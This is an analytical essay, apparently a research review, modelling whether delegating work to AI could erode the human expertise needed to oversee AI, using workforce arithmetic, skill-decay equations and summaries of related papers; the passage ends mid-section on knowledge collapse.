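# Does society's capacity for human oversight have a collapse threshold?

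## The question, the terms and a baseline without a threshold

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Sometimes the people overseeing a system only have to take over the task when it fails. Sometimes they have to find errors in output that looks fine and decide whether to override it. In the hardest cases, they have to judge when to rely on the system well enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone.

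A radiologist can do this with an AI-written scan report because of years spent reading scans. The definition assumes that such people exist and that a hospital can hire them. It is much less clear whether they will continue to exist, because the experience that makes a good overseer comes from doing the work that institutions are handing over to AI.

The worry is older than modern AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the point to AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, and adds that newcomers may never build the basic skills. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) explains that in many fields people become expert by repeating narrow, routine tasks, which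 institutions are most likely to give to AI first. Delegation therefore disrupts an early part of the *training pipeline*, the sequence of schooling, junior work and supervised practice that turns novices into experts.

An organisation can lose the ability to do a task and, less visibly, the ability to judge whether someone or something else has done it well. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of a project manager who lets an AI agent make the technical design decisions and then reviews them for budget and timeline. The manager cannot tell whether the design is secure or will still work with ten times as many users, even though the review looks like oversight on an organisation chart.

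This can become a problem for a whole profession because an institution that stops maintaining a skill bears only part of the resulting loss. A hospital that stops training junior radiologists saves money now, but the shortage of senior radiologists comes much later and affects every hospital that hires from the same pool. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models one version of this for *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and contact with experts and find hard to write down. Novices in Ide's model have no savings and cannot borrow against their future knowledge, so they work in exchange for access to a good mentor. Once a machine does the junior work more cheaply, they have little left to offer. The expert who automates the post keeps the saving, and a later generation bears much of the loss.

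Competition pushes the same way. An institution that keeps paying for human skill when its rivals don't has higher costs, and it can't keep the benefit to itself. It therefore matters how much skill survives if only some institutions keep paying. If the supply of capable people shrinks roughly in proportion to the work people still do, each of these institutions preserves its own portion. But if the supply collapses once that work falls below some level, a small group of institutions may preserve nothing, and one more joining them might be enough to prevent the collapse.

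### Gradual disempowerment and the word "irreversible"

The best-known version of the wider argument is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, because AI becomes the more competitive choice in one role after another. Societies have served human interests tolerably well partly because they needed people to staff offices, serve as soldiers, pay taxes and spend their wages. If AI removes that need, it also removes much of the pressure to keep people content.

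Two steps in the argument bear directly on oversight. First, firms that keep strict human control fall behind firms that cede it, possibly until they can't compete at all. Second, in what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", firms and individuals stop investing in a skill they expect to be automated, and the resulting lack of skilled people makes the automation more necessary.

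Kulveit and colleagues write that all this could lead to an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, and they keep the phrase in the conference version, *Position* (2025). They mean influence over large social systems, which is broader than the supply of competent checkers. The loss would be irreversible because drift in one system weakens the others that might have corrected it. They don't name a level of human participation that would act as a collapse threshold, and they list "key thresholds or tipping points" among the questions for future research.

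An irreversible change need not be sudden, either. In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) compared cases from magnets to lakes to segregated neighbourhoods, and found that abruptness, irreversibility and failure to recover do not usually occur together. Freezing water, for example, is abrupt but reversible. They report only limited evidence of a single tipping point for the Amazon as a whole, yet forest losses there are very hard to undo on a human timescale. A slow, smooth and permanent loss of human skill would be a harm of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe, even without a threshold.

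Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedbacks in their account all push in one direction. In that account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies mobilise, reinterpret what is happening to them and sometimes reverse course. This seems a fair criticism of the forecast. But resistance takes time to form, and its value depends on what is left when it does. If the decline is smooth, a society that changes course late still has a smaller profession to rebuild from, but past a collapse threshold it may have no one who can teach.

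The disempowerment argument is mostly about the amount of work people do, and it gives reasons to expect that amount to keep falling. What happens to human skill at any given amount of work is a separate question, and discussing it requires defining some terms.

### The terms

*Oversight capacity* is the supply of people able to check AI work, correct it and take it over, together with the institutions that train them. The *human-run share* is the fraction of institutions, or of the work in a field, in which people still do the skilled work themselves. *Partial restraint* means that some but not all institutions limit what they delegate to AI.

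In a *smooth decline*, capacity falls roughly in step with the human-run share, with no jump. A *collapse threshold* is a level, of the share or of expertise itself, below which capacity falls to near zero instead of settling at an intermediate level. Losing 70% of a profession is a disaster for many purposes, but it is not a collapse in this sense if the remaining 30% carries on training successors.

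The remaining terms come from the study of systems that change over time. A *steady state* is a level at which a quantity stays because gains and losses balance, as in a bath with the tap running and the plug out. A *tipping point* here means an unstable steady state, a level above which the quantity recovers and below which it keeps falling. Usage varies. Some of the definitions that Krueger and colleagues review count gradual change as tipping, while others require feedback, a threshold and persistence. *Predicting tipping points* (2026), which is about the Earth system, uses the term only for the move from one stable state to another when both are possible under the same conditions. *Hysteresis* is failure to recover after the original cause of a decline has gone. *AI Debris* (2026) gives the example of a company that withdraws a failed AI system and expects its old abilities to return,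 but its skilled staff have left, taking knowledge that nobody wrote down.

### Three claims that share a word

People who say that human expertise has a threshold may mean any of these:

1. Capacity steps down at some human-run share. A field copes at 45%, say, and fails at 35%.
2. Expertise has a tipping point. Experts make experts, so if the stock of expertise falls too low it goes on falling.
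3. A profession needs a minimum absolute number of people, to fill a school, sustain an examining board or keep a journal alive.

The three thresholds differ in what one would have to measure and in how much delegating less to AI could help. A step in the human-run share concerns how work is divided between people and AI, so institutions can stay above it by agreeing to delegate less. A tipping point concerns the stock of expertise, so a profession could fall below one after a war or a ten-year hiring freeze, with no AI involved, and returning to the old division of work would then not rescue it. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, calls such a level a "minimum viable capability" and derives it by assuming that weak skills are disproportionately hard to rebuild. Whether a field keeps the minimum number of people depends also on the size of the country,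 since a large country can delegate most of a field and still have enough people to fill a school, which a small country may never have had.

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) define the threshold by AI capability relative to a human expert's. In their model, once this ratio passes about 0.85, people delegate so much that their own skill collapses. By their benchmark measure, GPT-4 had reached that value in March 2023. The value is not a share of delegated work, and it does not directly show how many institutions must hold back.

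The three claims can also lead to one another. A small worked example shows how a minimum number of people can produce a step in the human-run share without a tipping point.

### A profession with no threshold

Suppose 1,000 people enter a profession each year when every institution is human-run. Careers last 30 years on average, and for simplicity, one person in thirty leaves each year, whatever their age. The profession then settles at 30,000 people, because at that size as many people leave each year as enter.

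Now let 70% of institutions hand the work to AI. They sack nobody, but they stop recruiting, so the human-run share is 30% and only 300 people enter each year. Departures exceed arrivals until the profession is down to 9,000, where one in thirty leaving is again 300 a year. In general, if the share drops at once from 100% to h, the number in post after t years is

N(t) = 30,000 × h + 30,000 × (1 − h) × e^(−t/30)

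The first part is the level at which the profession settles, and it is proportional to the share. It is 18,000 at 60% and 3,000 at 10%. The formula has no special value of h, so it serves as a baseline, and something must be added to it to produce a collapse threshold.

The second part, the people still working in institutions that no longer recruit, shrinks slowly. Ten years after the change it is still about 15,000, so the whole profession numbers about 24,000, a fall of a fifth. A ministry that relied on this headcount could underestimate the loss of capacity, because many of those counted no longer practise. Only the 9,000 in human-run institutions are certain to be doing the work daily. If unused skill fades at all quickly, the capacity available after ten years is nearer to 9,000 than to 24,000.

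Partial restraint works well in the baseline. The institutions that hold back keep 9,000 people in post permanently, even if no others join them, and each further institution that holds back adds its own share to that number.

That holds only while the human-run share stays constant. If competition reduces the share by two percentage points a year, recruitment stops after 50 years, with 14,600 people left in the profession. If restraint halves the pace to one point a year, the profession still has 22,300 people at year 50, and recruitment lasts until year 100. Restraint of this kind slows the decline, which may be very valuable, but it doesn't keep the profession at a stable level. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps" because they have in mind a case where competition puts holdouts at such a disadvantage that they keep giving up or failing. Their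 pessimistic conclusion follows if the share keeps falling, even without a collapse threshold.

### The same profession with one school

Add a single fact. The profession has one training school, and the school needs 400 entrants a year to stay open.

If the human-run share is 40% or more, the result is the same as in the baseline. At 41%, for example, the profession still settles at 12,300. At 39%, the school closes, nobody enters, and the profession eventually dies out. At 30%, the profession settled at 9,000 in the baseline but now falls to zero, even though the institutions that held back are still willing to hire people.

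| Years after the share drops to 30% | In post, no minimum | In post, school closes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 26,800 | 25,400 |
| 10 | 24,000 | 21,500 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 15,400 |
| 30 | 16,700 | 11,000 |
| 60 | 11,800 | 4,100 |
| 100 | 9,700 | 1,100 |

After ten years the two professions differ by only about 2,500 people, though one is heading for a stable 9,000 and the other will disappear. This small gap doesn't depend on the assumption about careers. If everyone serves exactly 30 years, the ten-year figures are 23,000 and 20,000. Employers may notice even less than the table suggests, because the human-run institutions have 9,000 posts to fill and the profession still has at least 9,000 people for some 36 years after the school closes. If staff from the delegating institutions are willing to move and have kept their skills, the human-run institutions could fill every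 post for a generation.

Court reporting in the United States shows the same lag. AAERT (2025), the trade body for digital recording, puts the fall in enrolment at schools for stenographers, who take down speech on a special keyboard, at 74%, with about 42% of programmes closed in a decade. AAERT's *2025 Court Reporting Industry Trends* (2025) reports that the number of stenographers fell by just 21% over that decade. The baseline formula, with a 74% cut in recruits, also gives a 21% fall after ten years. The exact match is partly luck, since the formula assumes that the cut came all at once. AAERT also has an interest in reporting a shortage, because digital recording competes with stenography, but the size of the lag is still believable.

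Output can lag even further. In *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the model firm's ability to work out and write down new ways of doing its own work declines first, and keeps declining for a decade before the firm loses any production.

Watching recruitment instead of headcount reveals a profession's minimum only after the school has closed, when it is easy to tell 300 entrants a year from none. At a share of 42%, a profession that needs at least 400 entrants a year has the same headcount and recruitment as one with no minimum. Nobody can tell that the first is 20 entrants a year above its minimum without knowing how many the school needs to stay open.

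Such minimums exist, sometimes in law. *Section 3345.454* of the Ohio Revised Code requires public universities to end any undergraduate programme that awards fewer than five degrees a year on average over three years. Indiana's minimum is 15 graduates a year for a bachelor's degree and 7 for a master's, and the Indiana Commission for Higher Education (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of the state's roughly 2,300 public programmes fell below one of its minimums. Programmes that miss a minimum don't always close. About 470 of those in Indiana will continue. Of the 36 programmes at Ohio University (2026) that missed the Ohio minimum, 17 are closing, 16 will merge with similar programmes and three have waivers. A merger may reduce teaching in the specialism without ending it.

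Most professions also have more than one school, and this changes the result more than any waiver. Suppose the 1,000 entrants are split among ten schools that each need 40. If recruits stay evenly spread as the share falls, all ten schools reach their minimum together at 40%, and the collapse is as sharp as before. If recruits move to the surviving schools as others close, 300 a year are enough to keep seven open, and the profession settles at 9,000, as though there were no minimum. The threshold then falls to a share of 4%, where the last school runs short. Krueger and colleagues describe the same effect in materials under load. A bundle of identical fibres snaps all at once, while damage in a bundle of very unequal fibres builds gradually, with no single breaking point.

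Stenography schools declined gradually. Almost 1,000 students graduated from more than 100 certified schools in 1996, according to Government Technology, and some years later 62 schools were producing fewer than 350. The stenographers' association, NCRA, counted 26 approved programmes in its *2019 Annual School Report*, three of which were winding down.

In the one-school case, restraint is a *threshold good*, a shared benefit that exists only if enough parties contribute. Institutions covering 30% of the work achieve nothing lasting by holding back, but if institutions covering a further 10% joined them, the profession would keep 12,000 people permanently. Whether they would join depends on what each institution expects the others to do. The step is also reversible for a long time. Ten years after the closure there are still 21,500 people to draw teachers from, and if the share recovers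 to 50% and somebody pays to reopen the school, the profession keeps shrinking for a while but levels off at 15,000 instead of dying out. The example has a step in the human-run share but no tipping point, because nothing in it makes expertise harder to rebuild as it gets scarcer.

The 40% figure applies only to this profession in this country. One school that needs 400 entrants a year would close below a share of 4% in a country with 10,000 entrants a year, and below 80% in a country with 500.

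## Testing whether lost practice makes further loss faster

In the one-school profession, the remaining experts teach as well as before. Expertise has a tipping point only if losing one expert makes it harder to replace the next.

The fact that experts train experts is not enough to make further loss faster. If each expert can train two novices, half as many experts can train half as many novices, but the profession also has half as many departures to replace. The decline speeds up only if each remaining expert trains fewer novices than before. That could happen where a trainee needs several kinds of specialist at once. Suppose every hospital trains its juniors with one surgeon and one anaesthetist. If half of each leave at random, only about a quarter of the hospitals still have both and can train juniors.

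### One exponent and three professions

Battu expresses the difference as a single exponent. The model tracks *adaptive capacity*, the ability of a worker, firm or research team to cope with unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is close to oversight capacity, since people most need an overseer when AI output goes wrong in an unfamiliar way, though it leaves out routine checking. Write z for capacity and s for practice, the amount of independent diagnosis, testing and revision that people still do, also on a scale from 0 to 1. Capacity then changes at the rate

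dz/dt = η × s × z^γ × (1 − z) − ρ × (1 − s) × z

The part before the minus sign is the gain. The regeneration rate η sets how much capacity a given amount of practice builds, and the factor (1 − z) slows the gain as capacity nears its maximum. The factor z^γ makes the gain depend on how much capacity already exists. The part after the minus sign is the loss. Capacity fades at the depreciation rate ρ when there is no practice and doesn't fade when there is full practice.

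AI enters the model through s. In Battu's example, practice is 0.85 without AI and falls steadily to 0.25 at full AI use, because the tool gives the answer before the user has looked for one. A tool that made users diagnose the problem first could raise practice, and the effect of AI use would then be reversed.

The exponent γ determines how much the gain shrinks as capacity falls. Suppose capacity halves from an already low level. The loss also halves, whatever γ is. If γ is 2, the gain falls to about a quarter of its previous value, so capacity becomes harder to sustain. If γ is 1, the gain roughly halves and the balance stays about the same. If γ is 0.5, the gain falls only to about 71%, so the remaining capacity grows back relatively faster.

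A steady state requires gain to equal loss. Dividing both by z gives

z^(γ − 1) × (1 − z) = ρ(1 − s) / (ηs)

The right-hand side depends only on practice and grows as practice falls. With γ at 2, the left-hand side is z(1 − z), which peaks at a quarter when z is one half. Once practice is so low that the right-hand side exceeds a quarter, loss exceeds gain at every level of capacity, and capacity falls to zero from any starting point. Setting the right-hand side equal to a quarter gives the critical level of practice, 4ρ / (η + 4ρ). Battu sets the regeneration rate η to 4 and the depreciation rate ρ to 1, so the critical level is 0.5.

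When γ is 1, the left-hand side is 1 − z, so capacity settles at 1 − ρ(1 − s)/(ηs) as long as that expression is positive. When γ is below 1, the left-hand side grows without limit as z approaches zero, so gain and loss always balance at some positive capacity if people practise at all.

Battu calculates only the case where γ is 2. The table's figures for γ = 1 and γ = 0.5 are new calculations using the same equation and the same two rates. They show where a profession ends up if it starts at full capacity.

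| Practice | Capacity, γ = 2 | Capacity, γ = 1 | Capacity, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

With an exponent of 2, the profession still has half its capacity at the critical level of practice, and any further drop in practice takes capacity to zero. With an exponent of 1, capacity shrinks continuously and reaches zero at a practice level of 0.2. Losing one percentage point of practice lowers capacity by about one point when practice is near 0.5 and by about six points when it is just above 0.2. Someone with a few years of noisy data could therefore easily mistake the decline for a jump. But capacity recovers as it would after a smooth decline. If practice returns to 0.3, capacity rises back to 0.42 from whatever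 remains. With an exponent of 0.5, capacity never reaches zero.

At practice levels of 0.6 and above, the three professions differ in skill by at most 0.06, which is too little to tell which exponent a profession has.

An exponent of 2 also produces hysteresis. When practice is above 0.5, capacity has a tipping point between zero and its healthy level. The tipping point is 0.05 when practice is 0.85, and 0.21 when practice is 0.6. If a profession's capacity has fallen to 0.15, that capacity therefore recovers when practice returns to 0.85, but keeps shrinking when practice returns only to 0.6.

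This puts a time limit on partial restraint. Suppose AI cuts practice from 0.85 to 0.25, and let one unit of time be how long wholly unpractised capacity takes to fall by 63%. Raising practice back to 0.6 works only within about the first 2.8 units, while restoring it to 0.85 works for about 5.1. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites half-lives of weeks to months for unpractised cognitive skills. With a half-life of six months, the limits would be about two years for the partial return and less than four for the full one. An institution with good records and retired staff it can call on may well lose skills more slowly than a person does.

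How much the threshold matters depends on how far the exponent exceeds 1. At 1.5, the critical level of practice is 0.39, and a third of capacity remains when the jump comes. At 1.1, the critical level is 0.26, and capacity has already fallen to 0.09, so the jump removes little. The critical level also depends on the ratio of the two rates. With an exponent of 2, a profession needs practice of 0.8 to survive if regeneration is 1 instead of 4, but only 0.2 if regeneration is 16. The figure of 0.5 therefore can't be applied to any actual profession.

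Battu assumes an exponent above 1 but does not measure it. Battu's reason is that rebuilding a weak capability often needs working routines, mentors, institutional memory and some base of competence, all of which may be gone. This is plausible for many fields, but Battu also says that the numbers are uncalibrated and that an exponent between 0 and 1 would give smooth recovery.

Economists who model individual workers sometimes assume that smoother shape. In *The Collapse of Human Capital Ladders in Recessions* (2026), a worker's skill in the next period depends on current skill raised to the power of about 0.85 for high-school graduates and 0.71 for college graduates. These exponents link skill in one period to skill in the next, so they can't be compared directly with the one in the table. But because they are below 1, a worker who has fallen behind catches up in relative terms. Both assumptions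 could be right, because a junior catches up quickly by learning from colleagues who know the job, which isn't possible in a firm where everyone has forgotten it. Studies of individual learners therefore can't determine the exponent for a whole profession.

The equation also treats capacity as one common stock, but the effect of partial restraint depends heavily on how the remaining practice is distributed. With an exponent of 2 and people still doing 40% of the work, capacity falls to zero everywhere if every hospital keeps 40% of its practice. If 40% of hospitals instead keep all of their practice and train their own staff, those hospitals stay at full capacity and the country keeps 40% of its total, the same smooth decline as in the baseline. Concentrating practice helps less if these hospitals depend on mentors or examining boards they share with the rest, because the average across all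 hospitals then matters again.

### Thresholds that arise from the choice to delegate

Park and colleagues obtain a collapse without an exponent above 1. Their model follows human capability H and the delegated fraction of tasks D, with K standing for the AI's capability relative to an expert's:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = c(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

People learn at rate α on the tasks they still do themselves and forget at rate β on those they delegate. Learning is nearly proportional to existing capability, as with an exponent of 1, and the small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people relearn from nothing. In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI is more capable than the person, at a sensitivity c, and also when others delegate, with D̄ as the average across the population and δ as the strength of social pressure. (The original has γ in place of c, which would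 clash with the exponent above.)

If delegation (D) stays fixed at a given level, the level at which human capability (H) settles falls smoothly, without a jump, as that fixed D is set higher. With the paper's baseline learning rate of 0.05 and forgetting rate of 0.03, and leaving out ε, capability settles at 0.4 when people delegate half their tasks and at zero when they delegate 62.5%. Two outcomes are possible only because D responds to H. A person whose skill falls below the AI's delegates more, practises less and loses more skill.

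The skilled state, with full capability and no delegation, is stable as long as K is below 1, while the dependent state, with no capability and full delegation, is stable at every K. A population with neither capability nor delegation leaves that state because people start to learn. An unstable steady state lies between the skilled and dependent states, on the boundary between populations that recover and those that decline. As K rises to 1, this unstable state merges with the skilled state, and above 1 only the dependent state is stable.

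Park and colleagues report a threshold at a K of 0.85, where average final capability in their simulations falls most steeply as K rises. The equations contain nothing special at that value. The simulations covered 100 people for 200 steps, and were run 50 times at each of 50 values of K between 0.50 and 0.99. Average final capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, then fell to 0.594 at a K of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95.

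They attribute this to random fluctuations that push people across the boundary before K reaches 1. The starting point probably matters too. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 already outperforms most of them. In a version without randomness, where people start at 0.95 with almost no delegation, capability stays near its maximum for every K below 1.

Park and colleagues also simulated what happens beyond the 0.85 threshold, which AI has already passed by their benchmark measure. They set K at 0.9 and varied the fraction of tasks that people had to do without AI. Human capability ended at 0.159 when that fraction was zero, 0.218 at 10%, 0.305 at 20%, 0.418 at 30% and 0.528 at 40%.

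There is no threshold in these numbers. Each additional ten percentage points of practice adds between 0.06 and 0.11 to capability, so the benefit grows gradually. The abstract's statement that 20% mandatory practice "preserves 92% more capability" may suggest a larger benefit than the paper found. The 92% is relative to 0.159, so people are still left with less than a third of full competence.

A smooth average may also hide a split within the population, since some of the simulated people keep high skill while the skill of others collapses. For a profession, this could be better than a uniform decline. A profession with an average skill of 0.3 can still check AI work and teach if about a third of its members are fully competent, but it may be unable to do either if everyone is at 0.3.

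AI failures preserve skill in the same way, because each outage makes everyone practise. With K at 0.9, capability ended at 0.127 when the AI never failed, 0.16 when it was unavailable 5% of the time, 0.208 at 12%, 0.278 at 20% and 0.346 at 25%. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models how much a firm should invest in the skill of workers who step in when AI fails, and it has the same implication. More reliable AI makes human skill less necessary and gives people fewer occasions to use it, so they must stay more involved in the rest of the work to keep their skill. A profession that now gets some practice from its tools' mistakes will get less as the tools improve, unless it schedules other practice.

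Park and colleagues' own equation does not support their claims that the dependent state is practically irreversible and that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. In their supplement, they write that capability would take about 2,000 steps to climb from zero to half with all AI removed. Solving the equation with their baseline rates gives about 92, and a sensitivity analysis in their main text gives a recovery time of 77.8. At full delegation, capability takes about 70 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.1. If that loss took a decade, regaining half of full capability would take about 13 years. Recovery would still be difficult, because people would have to stop delegating for all of that time while the AI was better than they were.

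They fit the model to school test scores, but they write that current evidence supports its decay rates and not the threshold or the two stable states. They consider the threshold a hypothesis until long-term studies test it.

The same pattern appears in several related models. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) proves that, in its model, skill has a single stable level when delegation stays fixed, but two stable outcomes appear when people delegate more after seeing the AI do better. Better AI also enlarges the range of starting points from which a learner in the model ends up with low skill.

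Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, assumes that people learn at a rate that doesn't depend on how many experts are left. The model still has two stable states, because people copy whoever is doing better. The speed of relearning determines whether a population can return to working without AI, and the speed of forgetting determines how easily it tips into dependence. A period of cheap AI can be enough to tip it. In one set of simulations, about four months was enough, assuming people reconsider their use of AI weekly and skills take about five weeks to adjust. The model is uncalibrated, so its mechanism is more informative than the four-month figure.

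Lambiotte also finds that populations with the same fraction of AI users and the same average skill can end in opposite states, depending on who has the skill. In one case, a unit of skill in someone who worked without AI affected the outcome about three times as much as a unit in an AI user, whose skill was fading.

These results depend on further assumptions. Frigerio and colleagues find hysteresis only if the effect of skill loss outweighs an opposing effect, the fall in the value of AI-assisted work as more people produce similar things. In their main example, where the unaided work of a fully skilled person is worth 1, AI use jumps up when the benefit of AI reaches 0.925 and drops back only when it falls to 0.325. If similarity reduces the value of the work strongly enough, the gap between these two levels disappears. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*,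 Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) obtain either a smooth decline or a sudden loss of general mental ability, depending on the parameters. They say that whether AI causes irreversible decline is an open empirical question.

The source of the threshold matters for policy. If it comes from people's choice to delegate, a rule that fixes the amount of practice removes the threshold, because skill can no longer influence delegation. If it comes from an exponent above 1, such a rule helps only if it sets practice high enough. With an exponent of 2 and the rates in the table, a profession that enforced 40% practice would still lose all its skill.

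### Why a manager may accept the loss

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) shows why a rule may be needed even if managers can see what delegation does to their staff. In its model, a decision-maker chooses how intensively a worker uses AI, knowing exactly how much skill the worker will lose. Learning in the model does not require existing skill, so at a fixed level of AI use, a worker's skill settles at a level proportional to the practice that remains.

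In a simple example using their equations, the worker's output without AI is 1. The tool adds a fixed benefit of 0.8 per unit of use and a further benefit that grows with the worker's skill, with mildly diminishing returns. Skill adjusts at 30% a year, and the manager discounts the future at 10% a year. The best choice is then to use AI for about 17% of the work. Output immediately rises by 13% and stays above its old level for five years, then falls below it and eventually settles almost 4% lower than it would have been without AI. The manager knows this and adopts the tool anyway, because at that discount rate the early gain is worth more than the later loss.

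Caosun and Aral suggest entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting as a job of this type. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) finds a similar reversal when workers choose their own effort. More AI assistance can lower their productivity once using it affects their skill. If managers have already accounted for skill loss, telling them about it will change little in such cases.

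A manager who expects to leave soon accepts even more skill loss. Caosun and Aral compare a manager with an effective tenure of three years and a worker planning a ten-year career. The manager sets AI use at 0.26, while the worker would choose 0.14. As a result, the worker's skill settles at 0.75 of its potential instead of 0.86. The disagreement grows if the skill is also valuable outside the firm, because the firm doesn't count that value. A software engineer in a city with many employers therefore has more reason to resist the manager's choice than one in a company town.

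In this example, a difference in incentives produces a moderate difference in skill. But it can determine how skilled a worker ultimately becomes when unskilled workers get nearly as good results from the tool as experts do. Less skilled workers then gain most from AI, use it most and lose skill fastest, while highly skilled workers gain little, use it sparingly and keep improving. If this effect is strong enough, workers who start below a certain level of skill end with none, and those who start above it reach their full potential.

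A shorter planning horizon raises the line. Workers whose skill falls between their own line and the manager's would become experts if they decided for themselves, but lose all their skill when the manager decides. For other workers, the outcome is the same whoever decides. In Caosun and Aral's numerical example, full potential is 5 and the line is at about 1.67, the value their formulas give for a decision-maker who attaches no importance to future skill. A more patient decision-maker would have a lower line.

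They expect such divisions mostly in occupations where expertise takes a long time to build. In such a profession, senior members could stay near their best for years while juniors fell below the threshold. Average skill would decline gradually, even though each worker was moving toward one extreme or the other.

### Finding the exponent of a real profession

The exponent describes how the speed of regrowth depends on how much capacity remains, so researchers would have to measure regrowth from different starting levels. They could compare two regions where a profession has shrunk, one to 10% of full capacity and the other to 20%, and where both then return to full practice with equally good recruits and funding. In Battu's equation, the region at 20% then adds capacity about 3.6 times as fast as the other if the exponent is 2, 1.8 times as fast if it is 1 and 1.3 times as fast if it is 0.5.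 The cause of the decline doesn't matter for this comparison, so researchers could study declines caused by a hiring freeze or a wave of retirements as well as those caused by AI.

Battu proposes a "path experiment", in which groups of workers reach the same level of AI assistance by different routes. One group might, for example, start with heavy assistance that is then reduced. Researchers then test everyone on unfamiliar problems and offer retraining to a randomly chosen subset. If only the current level of assistance affects performance, there is no stock of capacity for past use to deplete. If the groups perform differently and retraining closes the gap, past use has affected the workers' capacity.

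A mark of this kind does not establish a tipping point, because slow relearning leaves one too. Checking whether capacity rises or falls soon after practice returns can help distinguish the two without waiting for a full recovery. Suppose capacity is down to 0.1 and practice goes back up to 0.6. With an exponent of 2, capacity keeps falling, at first by 18% per time unit. With an exponent of 1, it starts to grow immediately and doubles in less than half a time unit.

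The experiment must also keep the amount of practice fixed during the recovery. If workers can choose how much to practice, those with weak skills may go back to the AI, and their skill will keep falling even in a field with an exponent of 1. Running the test once with fixed practice and once with free choice would show how much of the problem comes from learning and how much from delegation. The test has to cover a group large enough to include the teachers, because retraining a few radiologists in a well-staffed hospital only measures how fast they relearn when they have colleagues to ask.

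If nobody can run such a test, how a field trains its people gives some indication of the exponent. It is probably low if one expert can train a novice alone, or if textbooks, simulators and teachers from abroad can replace the experts who have left. It is probably higher if training takes a whole team, as with the surgeon and the anaesthetist, and if most of what the team knows is tacit.

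## Testing whether people stop learning when AI advice is good

People can also practice less because they see less reason to study. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community where everyone is free to learn and no skill fades from disuse. Good AI advice can still leave this community knowing nothing in the long run, because it removes each person's own reason to learn.

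They divide the knowledge a decision-maker needs into two kinds. *General knowledge* applies to many cases, like a doctor's understanding of how diseases develop and which treatments work. *Context-specific knowledge* concerns the case at hand, such as one patient's symptoms. General knowledge is a shared stock, not a number of people, so it differs from oversight capacity, but overseers need it. A doctor who doesn't understand the disease can't tell whether the AI's advice about the patient makes sense.

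*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* earlier used "knowledge collapse" to mean a narrowing of what people know that occurs because AI output tends towards the typical view. Acemoglu and colleagues use the phrase to mean that general knowledge falls to zero.

### How learning, advice and general knowledge interact

In each period of the model, a new group of people decides how much effort to put into learning. Their effort gives them context-specific knowledge, which improves their own decisions, and adds to general knowledge, which benefits everyone who comes later. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system and can publish a write-up of the fix, which mostly helps strangers. Each person's contribution to general knowledge is so small that people ignore it when they decide how much to learn.

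AI advice gives people knowledge about their specific case without the effort of studying it. The more accurate the advice, the less a person gains by also studying the case, so people study less. At first they are better off, because they make good decisions with less work. But they also add less to general knowledge, so the next group inherits less of it.

The model measures this stock as a precision, X, the inverse of the variance of the error in the community's best estimate. If effort adds E to the precision, the next group inherits

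1/X_next = 1/(X + E) + v

The drift variance v is how much the world changes between one group and the next, for instance through new diseases and treatments. If v is 1, X can never exceed 1. If X is 0.8 and effort adds 3.2, precision rises to 4 and the error variance falls to 0.25. Change then adds 1 to that variance, so the next group inherits a precision of 1/1.25, which is 0.8 again. With no effort, X would drop from 0.8 to 0.44 in one period and keep falling.

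Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. Under this assumption, the decline can reinforce itself, because as general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from studying their own cases and so study even less.

### Why an elasticity of 4 separates decline from collapse

Whether this ends in collapse depends on the *elasticity of effort*, the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. If the elasticity is 4, a 10% cut in the reward lowers effort by about a third.

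Suppose general knowledge is already scarce and then halves. The reward for learning falls to about 71% of its previous level, because the chance that a vague estimate is good enough to use varies with the square root of its precision. The effort needed to maintain the remaining knowledge falls to a quarter, because a vague estimate loses little precision when the world changes. If the elasticity of effort with respect to the reward is 4, actual effort also falls to a quarter, which is just enough. If it is 2, effort falls only to a half and knowledge recovers. If it is 6, effort falls to an eighth and knowledge keeps shrinking.

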